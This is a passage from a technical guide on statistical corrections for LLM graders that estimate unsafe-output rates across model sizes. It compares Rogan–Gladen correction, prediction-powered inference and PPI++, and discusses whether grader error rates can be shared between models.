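On the 1B model, the grader's bias is smaller than the typical error the audit adds. The uncorrected rate therefore has a smaller error on average than the corrected rate, although it is closer to the truth in only about half of audits. However, the uncorrected rate's confidence interval typically runs from 5.4% to 6.4%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. The correction also halves the typical error in the estimated change between the models, which is what a size study measures.

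Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ranked the six chatbots by win rate. The table shows how often each method recovered the exact human ranking in 100 random splits of the data.

| Grader | Comparisons with human labels | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

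GPT-4.1 already ranked the chatbots well, so the correction mostly added noise when it used few human labels. With four times as many labels, the correction improved the ranking. Correcting a good grader's measured rates with too few labels can therefore create differences between models that the measured rates did not show.

### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the measured rate, and a single label can determine whether this happens. Edwards and colleagues estimate HIV prevalence among 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. They take the test's error rates from another study, in which it detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would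 have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and −1.0% with two.

Negative estimates are more likely when the behaviour is rare. Flor and colleagues got impossible values, below 0% or above 100%, in 4% of their simulated data sets, but they drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were close to 0%. If the 70B model's true rate were 1%, about a third of audits with 200 safe outputs would give a negative estimate.

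Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes sense for a single model but can distort a comparison. If both models in the running example had a true rate of 1%, their corrected rates after this replacement would average about 1.2% for the 1B model and 1.6% for the 70B model. The 70B model's estimate is less precise, so it falls below zero more often and by more, and replacing the negative values with zero raises its average more. To avoid this small false trend, researchers can calculate the change from the original estimates, including negative ones. Another option is a Bayesian model, whose estimates cannot fall below zero. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, one such model was slightly more accurate overall than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

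A negative estimate can also mean that the error rates don't apply to the outputs being graded. The MLCommons benchmark's published false-positive rate is too high to fit its measured rate on plain requests, and using it would give a corrected rate of −59%. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to correct a rate in such cases until researchers know whether the error rates are reliable and relevant.

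### Graders with a small J

Dividing by J magnifies chance errors in the measured rate and the false-positive rate. A J of 0.78 multiplies an error in the measured rate by 1.3, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by 5. When J is zero, no correction is possible.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applies adjusted count to a grader with a J of only 0.35. The benchmark tests 17 language models for authoritarian attitudes. In one part, the models write open answers to statements from psychological questionnaires, and an answer counts as authoritarian only if all three graders label it that way. This rule keeps the false-positive rate at 3%, but sensitivity is only 38%. A measured rate of 10% becomes a corrected rate of 20%.

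Einwiller and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data. They resample the models' answers and the human-labelled answers together, so each repeat has its own measured rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate. The resulting intervals are wide.

| Model | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.7% | 7.4–35.7% |
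| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 11.0–42.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.4% | 34.4–100% |
| GigaChat 20B | 79.0% | 51.6–100% |

At the published error rates, GigaChat's corrected rate of 79% corresponds to a measured rate of about 31%. The human-labelled set had only 200 answers, so some resamples probably gave a sensitivity of 31% or less, which would raise the corrected rate to 100%. An interval that ignored the uncertainty in the error rates would have been much narrower.

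These separate intervals are a poor guide to the differences between models, because every model's correction uses the same estimates of sensitivity and false-positive rate. If those estimates are wrong, all the corrected rates move in the same direction. It is better to calculate the difference within each resample and take the interval from those differences, though even that interval leaves out any variation in the grader's errors between models.

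### A grader that flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a system that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The check flagged nothing in one batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the measured rate is zero, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero or less, however many defects there are.

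Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a check flags nothing, it provides no information about the true rate without independent human data. This is right for this check, which caught none of the 23 defects and so may well have a J of zero, but it would not be right for every grader. If an audit had shown that a grader catches 80% of unsafe outputs, and the grader then flagged none of 10,000 outputs, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.05%.

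When a check does flag something, they calculate that a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They offer this range only as an illustration. It assumes a specificity of 95% to 100%, which they did not measure, and a sensitivity of about 20%, which they measured on recurring problems rather than individual turns of conversation.

The check missed the defects largely because it failed a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation, but the check did not use its scores. The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and the check failed none of those 125. The developers could estimate a defect rate by auditing the notes against human labels, but they could not recover one by correcting the check's own results.

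## Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a grader with a small J makes its results unstable. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids that division. Humans label a random sample of a model's outputs, and researchers measure the gap between the human rate and the grader's rate on that sample. They then add the gap to the grader's rate on all the model's outputs:

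PPI estimate = grader's rate on all outputs + (human rate − grader's rate, both on the labelled sample)

Suppose humans label 300 outputs from the 70B model in the running example and find 15 unsafe (5.0%), while the grader flags 36 of the same 300 (12.0%). The human rate minus the grader's rate is −7.0 percentage points. The grader flags 11.6% of all the model's outputs, so the PPI estimate is 11.6% − 7.0% = 4.6%.

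Survey statisticians already used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They had in mind scientists with plenty of machine predictions, such as protein structures, and few direct measurements. For a rate, their 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the gap / number of human labels + variance of the grader's labels / number of graded outputs)

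The gap for an output is the human label minus the grader's label, so it is 1, 0 or −1. When the grader has labelled a very large number of outputs, the second term is close to zero, and the width of the interval depends on the human labels.

### Why a bad grader does not bias the estimate

On average, the human rate in a random sample equals the true rate, and the grader's rate in the sample equals its rate on all outputs. The two grader rates therefore cancel, leaving the true rate. If humans flagged 5% of the sample and the grader flagged every output, the estimate would be 100% + (5% − 100%) = 5%. This result doesn't depend on the grader's sensitivity or specificity, though a bad grader can make the interval wider.

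The argument depends on how researchers choose the labelled outputs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the grader wrongly flags 1% of the 70B model's short safe outputs and 9% of its long ones. If annotators skip the long outputs, the labelled sample has a human rate of 5.0% and a grader rate of 4.95%. The gap is almost zero, so the estimate for the 70B model stays near 11.6% and the false trend remains.

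The labelled outputs must also come from the same model and the same prompts as the graded ones. The gap on the 1B model is −0.9 points, and applying it to the 70B model would give 10.7% instead of 5%. Fiedler notes that, for this reason, PPI methods generally need human labels from each model being compared.

PPI also treats the human labels as correct, so it would reproduce any false trend in them, such as a decline caused by annotators skimming a large model's longer answers.

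Researchers must not tune the grader on the labelled sample. If they tuned it to match all 300 human labels, the gap would be zero and PPI would return the uncorrected rate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use one labelled dataset both to train a predictor and to correct its errors. It reports narrower intervals than those obtained by setting some of the labels aside for training.

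### PPI++ and its weight

Plain PPI can be less precise than using the human labels alone. On the 70B model, the grader wrongly flags so many safe outputs that the gap between its label and the human label varies more from output to output (variance 0.082) than the human labels do (0.048). With 300 human labels, the standard error is 1.65 points with plain PPI and 1.26 points without the grader.

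Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the grader a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human rate alone. The difference in brackets averages zero, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight affects only its precision. With very many graded outputs, the most precise choice is:

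λ = covariance of human and grader labels / variance of grader labels

For yes-or-no labels, this equals the unsafe share of flagged outputs minus the unsafe share of passed outputs. That is 67.8% − 1.1%, or 0.67, for the 1B model and 34.5% − 1.1%, or 0.33, for the 70B model. A flag is weaker evidence of an unsafe output for the 70B model, so it gets half the weight.

With a weight of about a third, the sample of 300 above gives an estimate of 5.0% + 0.33 × (11.6% − 12.0%) = 4.9%. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged outputs than usual, so it probably contained slightly more unsafe ones too, and the adjustment allows for that.

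In practice, researchers estimate λ from the same labelled sample. This adds a small bias that fades as the sample grows.

### What 300 human labels are worth

The gain in precision depends on the correlation between the human and grader labels, ρ. Its square is the share of the variance in the human labels that the grader's labels can predict. PPI++ removes that share, so with very many graded outputs the variance of the estimate is:

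variance = θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / n

Here θ is the true rate and n is the number of human labels. Without a grader, the variance would be θ(1 − θ) / n. PPI++ is therefore as precise as a larger set of human labels used alone:

effective label count = n / (1 − ρ²)

For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation follows from the true rate, the measured rate p, and J:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

| | 1B model | 70B model |
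|---|---|---|
| J | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Variance of human labels, θ(1 − θ) | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Variance of grader labels, p(1 − p) | 0.0555 | 0.1025 |
| Squared correlation, ρ² | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Effective label count from 300 human labels | 626 | 395 |

Most of the difference comes from the extra false positives, which nearly double the variance of the grader's labels on the 70B model without adding information about which outputs are unsafe. Researchers would need about 476 human labels on the 70B model to get the same precision as 300 labels on the 1B model.

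These counts assume an unlimited number of graded outputs, so more grading cannot raise them. With 10,000 graded outputs per model, the effective counts are already 607 and 391.

### How PPI++ compares with other corrections

The next table compares four ways of using the same 300 randomly chosen human labels per model, again with very many graded outputs.

| Method | Effective labels, 1B | Effective labels, 70B | Standard error of the change between models |
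|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 326 | 95 | 2.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 300 | 300 | 1.8 points |
| Plain PPI | 493 | 175 | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 626 | 395 | 1.4 points |

PPI++ gives a 95% margin of 2.7 points for the change. A typical study would then report roughly no change and rule out the 5.7-point rise in the measured rates. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of about 4 points.

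The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It does not use the share of the labelled sample that is unsafe, which is also an estimate of the true rate. PPI++ in effect combines both estimates, so its effective count is exactly 300 higher for each model.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, a tool from statistical theory that identifies the lowest variance a well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. For yes-or-no labels, their efficient estimator is simple:

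estimate = share flagged × unsafe share of labelled flagged outputs + share passed × unsafe share of labelled passed outputs

Suppose 12 of the 36 flagged outputs and 3 of the 264 passed outputs in the 70B sample were unsafe. The estimate is 11.6% × 12/36 + 88.4% × 3/264 = 4.9%, the same as with PPI++. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equally precise in large samples when λ is optimal. They also prove that plain PPI is less precise than PPI++ in general, and that Rogan–Gladen is less precise than plain PPI unless the grader is perfect.

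Their simulations agree with the theory. Each used 2,000 outputs, with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled by humans, and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide. The simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%, so they did not cover rare behaviour.

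Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with human labels on 10%. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. They did not include intervals from the human labels alone, but for 41 to 49 labels and win rates near 50%, the standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points. Even the best methods were therefore probably no better than using the human labels alone, which is plausible because J was only 0.14 to 0.46 and the graders could predict little of the variance in the human votes.

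The equivalence between PPI++ and the efficient estimator holds for yes-or-no labels. If a grader gives scores instead, the unsafe share may not rise linearly with the score, in which case using a single weight wastes information. In another simulation, with a three-level rating, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average outcome separately at each level.

### Stratified PPI

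A grader may be more reliable on some kinds of output than on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the outputs into groups, applies PPI++ with a separate λ in each, and combines the results in proportion to group size. Its rule for dividing human labels between groups works like Neyman allocation, except that it favours groups where the grader predicts the human label poorly.

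In the running example, dividing outputs by length helps a little. If the grader's false positives depend on length as before, the best λ is higher for short outputs, where flags are more trustworthy. With labels divided in proportion to group size, the effective label count rises from 626 to 712 for the 1B model and from 395 to 411 for the 70B model. The 70B model gains less because most of its outputs are long and so have the higher error rate.

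Grouping outputs by the grader's verdict helps more, but only if researchers don't allocate labels in proportion to group size. Proportional allocation gives the same precision as ordinary PPI++. The best split, which is the Neyman allocation described for the audit, gives flagged outputs 67 of the 300 labels for the 1B model and 111 for the 70B model. This raises the effective counts to about 926 and 645. Every output within a group has the same verdict, so λ no longer has any effect and the gain comes entirely from the allocation.

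Fisch and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, sorting examples into ten groups by the grader's score. One dataset contained 2,727 machine-written summaries, each with a human judgement on whether the source document fully supported it. With 300 human labels, the stratified interval was about as narrow as the interval from 600 human labels alone. In simulations with two groups, stratifying gave no benefit when the grader behaved the same in both. When the grader's bias differed between the groups, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, and stratifying restored most of the benefit.

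To divide human labels between groups, they used the grader's own confidence to predict where its labels would match the human labels poorly. The estimate stays valid even if those confidence scores are wrong, but it may be less precise, as Liu and colleagues found with an overconfident grader. The method also requires researchers to choose the groups before collecting the human labels.

### Estimating a trend line directly

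A size study usually has more than two models and wants the slope of unsafe behaviour against the logarithm of model size. The *PPI++* paper gives a procedure for regression coefficients, including those of linear and logistic regression. With equal numbers of outputs and human labels from every model, the linear version becomes:

PPI++ slope = slope of human labels + λ × (slope of grader labels on all outputs − slope of grader labels on the labelled sample)

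Suppose four models all have a true rate of 5%, and the grader's false-positive rate rises from 2% to 8% with model size.

| Model | True rate | Measured rate | Average human-minus-grader gap | Effective labels from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.0% | 5.9% | −0.9 points | 626 |
| 4B | 5.0% | 7.8% | −2.8 points | 485 |
| 17B | 5.0% | 9.7% | −4.7 points | 427 |
| 70B | 5.0% | 11.6% | −6.6 points | 395 |

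The measured rate rises by 3.1 points for each tenfold increase in size. The gap falls by the same amount, so on average the corrected slope is zero. Its standard error is 0.91 points per tenfold increase with the human labels alone, 0.99 with plain PPI and 0.72 with PPI++. The PPI++ figure uses a separate λ for each model, which Fisch and colleagues' method allows if each model is its own group. A single λ for all four would raise the standard error only to 0.74. Fisch and colleagues prove that their intervals are valid for regression in large samples, but their experiments cover only averages.

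Estimating the slope directly makes good use of the labels when each model has too few to estimate its own rate precisely. The grader's errors do not have to follow a straight line across model sizes, because the human labels correct them at every size. The interval describes only these four models, so it does not measure how much the slope would differ in another family.

### When the behaviour is rare

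PPI++ helps less as unsafe outputs become rarer. The next table keeps the grader's error rates from the running example and changes only the true rate of unsafe outputs.

| True rate | Unsafe outputs expected among 300 human labels | Effective labels, 1B | Effective labels, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 912 | 574 |
| 5% | 15 | 626 | 395 |
| 1% | 3 | 386 | 321 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 309 | 302 |

At a true rate of 0.1%, almost everything the grader flags is a false positive, so its labels are almost useless for predicting how the true rate varies by chance between samples. The best λ is therefore close to zero, and the estimate is nearly the same as the rate from the human labels alone.

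The intervals also become unreliable, because the usual formula assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the estimate depends on a handful of unsafe outputs. At a true rate of 1%, a nominal 95% interval from 300 human labels alone contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and PPI++ with a small λ gives nearly the same interval.

About one sample in 20 would contain no unsafe outputs. The estimated λ would then be zero, and PPI++ would give a rate of 0% with an interval of zero width. Researchers should not publish that interval. The Wilson method described earlier gives an upper limit of 1.3% from the same 300 labels.

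Plain PPI has a different problem in that it can give a negative estimate of the rate. With 300 labels and a true rate of 1% on the 70B model, the estimate would be negative about a quarter of the time.

Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%, but this does not work for an estimate of zero or below. Fisch and colleagues warn that their method guarantees coverage only in large samples, and suggest other techniques when small-sample performance matters. The original PPI paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes intervals that do not rely on a large-sample approximation, but these are usually wider. Sampling by verdict eases the underlying shortage of unsafe outputs.

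### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that under certain conditions no correction method can make human labels worth more than twice their number. They score a safe output as 1, so a model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe. The limit applies if:

agreement between grader and humans is at least 50% and no higher than the share of outputs that are safe

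The proof covers yes-or-no labels from both the grader and the humans. It assumes that researchers choose the human-labelled outputs independently and at random, and that the remaining graded outputs are a separate random sample. It applies to every unbiased estimator that uses only these labels and does not model how they depend on the prompt. Under the agreement condition, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the effective label count cannot exceed 2n.

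Dorner and colleagues interpret the condition as a grader that is no better at its task than the model it grades. That fits a multiple-choice exam, where both the grader and the model try to find the correct answer. For safety, it is clearer to say that the limit applies when the grader's error rate is at least as high as the model's true unsafe rate.

| | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's error rate | 2.9% | 8.6% |
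| True unsafe rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Does the limit apply? | No | Yes |
| Effective labels per human label | 2.09 | 1.32 |

The limit can therefore apply to a capable grader simply because the behaviour is rare. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the limit applies unless the grader agrees with humans on more than 99% of all outputs. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for graders accurate enough that the first does not apply. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, this looser limit is 2/ε. For the 1B model, ε is 0.58, so the limit is 3.4, well above the 2.09 that PPI++ achieves.

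A grader can save far fewer human labels than this limit allows, even if it has high agreement with humans and measures the correct rate. Suppose a model's true rate is 5% and a grader flags 5% of its outputs at random. The grader agrees with humans on 90.5% of outputs and its measured rate is correct, but its labels are unrelated to the human ones. Researchers cannot know that the measured rate is correct without checking it, and the check needs as many human labels as estimating the rate without a grader.

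In experiments on exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a grader cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 chose between chatbot answers, the reduction was less than half for all six models tested. Using the grader's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no label increased the reduction, but it was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these experiments used safety labels.

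Researchers can exceed the limit by sampling non-uniformly. On the 70B model, dividing 300 labels between flagged and passed outputs in the best proportion makes them as informative as 645 uniformly sampled labels, a factor of 2.15, even though the grader's error rate is above the unsafe rate. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not cover stratified sampling. In their tests, though, adding a grader's labels to a stratified sample rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two for the strongest models.

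## Whether error rates from one model can be used for another

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from every model in a comparison. The Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle do without them, because researchers can measure a grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate on one model and use them to correct another model's rate. These are shared error rates, as opposed to model-specific ones, which come from each model's own outputs. Sharing depends on an invariance assumption:

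probability of a flag, given the true label = the same for every model

Once we know whether an output is unsafe, knowing which model wrote it does not help us predict the grader's decision.

### The case for sharing

Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates on the labeled outputs also hold for new ones, and they give practical reasons for this. Human labels are expensive, so researchers collect them in advance and reuse them as new outputs arrive in batches. The grader and its instructions stay the same. If its error rates do too, the correction works even when the new outputs have a different true rate.

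Labeling outputs from each new model takes work, but often not much. At 45 seconds per label, the pace in Bin Safi's guidelines, one annotator could label 300 outputs in under four hours, though expert labels would cost more. New models arrive often, but they are also the most likely to write differently from the models already audited. An unchanged grader can make more mistakes when the outputs change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption that error rates carry over.

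Their last point is correct, and it is an advantage over other methods. The next table shows corrections learned on the 1B model applied to a second model. In one case only the true rate differs (10% instead of 5%), and in the other only the false-positive rate does (8% instead of 2%).

| Method | What must be the same for both models | Estimate when the true rate is 10% | Estimate when the false-positive rate is 8% |
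|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Plain PPI | Gap between human and grader rates | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Unsafe shares of flagged and passed outputs | Those two shares | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Correct answer | – | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Rogan–Gladen is the only method that gives the correct estimate in the first case, but it is the least accurate in the second, where its estimate is further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

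### What sharing does to a false trend

If researchers audited equal numbers of safe outputs from the 1B and 70B models and pooled them, they would find a false-positive rate of 5%, halfway between the two models' true rates of 2% and 8%. With a sensitivity of 80%, J would be 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

| Error rates used | 1B model | 70B model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (measured rates) | 5.9% | 11.6% | 5.7 points |
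| Pooled from both models | 1.2% | 8.8% | 7.6 points |
| From the 1B model | 5.0% | 12.3% | 7.3 points |
| From the 70B model | −2.9% | 5.0% | 7.9 points |
| Each model's own | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 points |

Every shared correction enlarges a trend that does not exist. The shared false-positive rate drops out when we subtract one corrected rate from the other, which leaves:

corrected difference = measured difference / J

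Sharing error rates between models always enlarges the measured difference between them, because J is below 1 for an imperfect grader. As long as J is positive, sharing also keeps the models in the same order, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking caused by the grader's errors.

The result can also look precise. With 10,000 graded outputs per model and an audit of 200 safe and 50 unsafe outputs from the 1B model, the shared correction gives a rise of 7.3 points with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. Correcting each model with its own audit of the same size typically gives no rise, with a margin of 5.7 points. The interval from the shared correction is about a quarter as wide, but it does not contain the true change.

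### How the bias grows as J falls

Fiedler derives the bias that borrowed error rates cause. For a safety grader, we can write it as:

bias = [true rate × difference in sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × difference in false-positive rate] / J

The differences are the borrowing model's error rates minus the lending model's. J is calculated from the lending model's error rates, and the true rate is that of the borrowing model. The bracketed term is the false difference given by the earlier formula for a flat true rate. In the running example it is 5.7 points, and dividing by the 1B model's J of 0.78 gives a bias of 7.3 points. With a J of 0.2, the bias would be 28.5 points. Only the borrowing model's estimate is biased, because the lending model's error rates are correct for its own outputs.

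Switching to PPI++ does not avoid the problem. If researchers have human labels only for the 1B model, they can estimate another model's rate by adjusting the 1B model's human rate by the difference between the two measured rates. Under the invariance assumption, that difference is J times the true one, so it needs a weight of 1/J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this weight is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the running example the weight would be 1.28, compared with 0.67 when PPI++ estimates the 1B model's rate from its own labels. As J approaches zero, the weight used with a model's own labels approaches zero, while the weight used with another model's labels grows without limit.

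Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by five points, using a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity. In one set, the difference in J between the models stayed at 0.05 while J itself varied. The shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference in accuracy less than 95% of the time even at moderate values of J, and less often still as J fell.

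The other set of simulations fixed J at 0.3 for one model and made the second model progressively easier to grade. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw grader labels. PPI++ with labels from each model kept coverage close to 95% in the first set and stayed comparatively stable in the second. Both sets satisfied the assumptions behind model-specific correction, so they favoured it.

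### The test on exam questions

Fiedler's test on real data uses the comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier, in which a "positive" is a correct exam answer. The questions come from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Fiedler set aside a third of them in each subject to estimate grader error. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new, unaudited one.

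The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points. The model-specific Rogan–Gladen correction used twice as many labels as the shared one. PPI++ used the same total, half from each model.

| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Model-specific Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
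| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In all eight comparisons, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw difference. PPI++ is closer than the raw difference in all but the two comparisons where the raw errors happened to cancel. PPI++ also needed no more labels than the shared correction, so sharing saved no money here.

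Biology is the worst case. With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared correction gives a 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4, which excludes zero and favours the wrong model. It estimates Gemma's accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure is 76.6%. Model-specific Rogan–Gladen avoids this false confidence, but its interval of −63.5 to +52.8 is too wide to show which model is better.

In biology, PPI++ gets the sign of the difference right but overestimates its size, and the true difference lies just outside its interval (5.9 to 23.7). One likely reason is the choice of labelled questions. Mistral Large has a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so PPI++ gives its verdicts a weight of about 0.08. The estimate for Gemma is therefore close to Gemma's accuracy on the labelled third of the questions, which may have been unusually easy for Gemma. Fiedler used one fixed split of the questions and warns that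 the intervals depend on it.

In mathematics the models are nearly tied, but the shared correction shows a clear advantage for Qwen with both graders. When Mistral Large is the grader, Fiedler's bias formula accounts for most of the error. It predicts that using Qwen's error rates will lower Gemma's estimated accuracy by 5.4 points, and the actual shortfall was 7.3 points.

This evidence comes from graders of exam answers, not safety graders, and covers only two models rather than a series of model sizes. Some of the J values are also lower than a usable safety grader should have.

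### Whether the difference in J gives enough warning

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates. This check gives a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where sharing them still fails.

Fiedler's full results suggest that researchers should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6.0 points lower on Gemma than on Qwen, with an interval of 2.1 to 9.9. In engineering, its specificity was 15.9 points lower on Gemma, with an interval of 7.3 to 24.5. The interval for the difference in J included zero in both subjects, because J combines the clear difference in one rate with a noisier estimate for the other. In engineering, the difference in the other rate also partly offset the clear one. Comparing the rates separately would still have missed some problems, because neither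 rate differed clearly between the two models when Gemma 4 31B graded mathematics.

The running example has the same weakness. With 200 safe and 50 unsafe audited outputs per model, the difference in J would be 0.06, which looks reassuring because it is well within the margin of about 0.16. But the false-positive rates would differ by 6 points, which is more than their margin of about 4.2. J is imprecise because sensitivity is estimated from only 50 unsafe outputs per model, although sensitivity hardly affects the measured rate of a rare behaviour.

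Fiedler uses these checks to warn against a shared correction, not to validate one. Validation would require showing that any difference in error rates is too small to matter. Suppose researchers will accept one percentage point of bias at a true rate of 5%. With a J of 0.78 and equal sensitivity, the two models' false-positive rates must then be within about 0.8 points of each other. If both rates are actually 2%, showing this takes about 2,200 labelled safe outputs per model. With that many labels, PPI++ could estimate the change between the models to within about one point without assuming equal error rates.

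Fiedler does allow researchers to share error rates between models in later evaluations, once they have established that the grader is stable across that set of models. They could then need fewer labels when they test the same models repeatedly, for example on new batches of similar prompts, but sharing does not help with a model outside the set.

### Testing each new model with a small sample

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, learn how grader scores relate to trusted labels on one system, then collect a small labelled sample from each new system. If the learned relationship's predictions match the sample's labels on average, they reuse it for that system. If not, they either relearn it or make no claim about the system's absolute score.

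They tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. The relationship also held for a near-copy of the original system, a premium system and one with different prompting. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, where the predictions were too high by 0.31, which the test detected. The recommended method ordered pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time, averaged across the test conditions. However, GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the test could not detect mistakes that GPT-5 and the grader shared.

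A shift of 0.31 is also much easier to detect than the errors that matter for rare behaviour. If researchers assume that the 70B model's flagged and passed outputs are unsafe as often as the 1B model's, they get a rate of 8.8% for the 70B model, which is 3.8 percentage points too high. A sample of 50 labelled outputs from the 70B model would miss this error about three times in four, and they would need about 260 for an 80% chance of catching it. With 260 labels from a model, they could use those labels to correct its rate instead.

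### Ranking models from grader labels alone

Researchers may need only the order of the models rather than their exact rates. If labels are yes-or-no, J is positive, and error rates are the same for every model (the invariance assumption), the measured rates preserve the true order and no human labels are needed. If error rates may differ between models, grader labels alone cannot establish the order. For example, measured rates of 5.9% and 11.6% could result from different error rates with equal true rates, as in the running example, or from a real rise with constant error rates.

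*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) studies when grader scores are enough to rank models correctly without any trusted scores. It represents models and graders as points in a simplex, the shape formed by all possible shares of each score. With two labels, the simplex is a line. If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, they shift the models' positions along the line and shrink the gaps between them, but the order stays the same. With three labels, the simplex is a triangle, and the ranking may be impossible to determine even when the error rates are the same for every model.

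For example, suppose a grader scores outputs as harmless (0), partly harmful (1) or fully harmful (2), and researchers rank two models by average score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded harmless, partly harmful, fully harmful | 60%, 25%, 15% | 45%, 50%, 5% |
| Average if every label is correct | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Average if the grader calls half of fully harmful outputs "partly harmful" | 0.70 | 0.65 |

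Model B is worse if the grader makes no mistakes, but model A is worse if the grader understates half of the fully harmful outputs. The labels are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which model is worse. That requires outside information about the grader's errors.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* concludes that uncertainty about the grader strongly affects how reliable a ranking is, and that existing methods leave this uncertainty out. The paper offers a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the ranking changes under different assumptions about the grader's errors. This analysis can reveal that a ranking is fragile, but its result depends on the range of assumptions researchers allow.

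### Assumptions weaker than invariance

Researchers can limit the assumption of equal error rates to outputs of similar length, as Lee and colleagues also suggest. This leads to the correction by length band described earlier. If length fully explains the grader's errors, its error rates on the 1B model's outputs within each band also apply to the 70B model's outputs.

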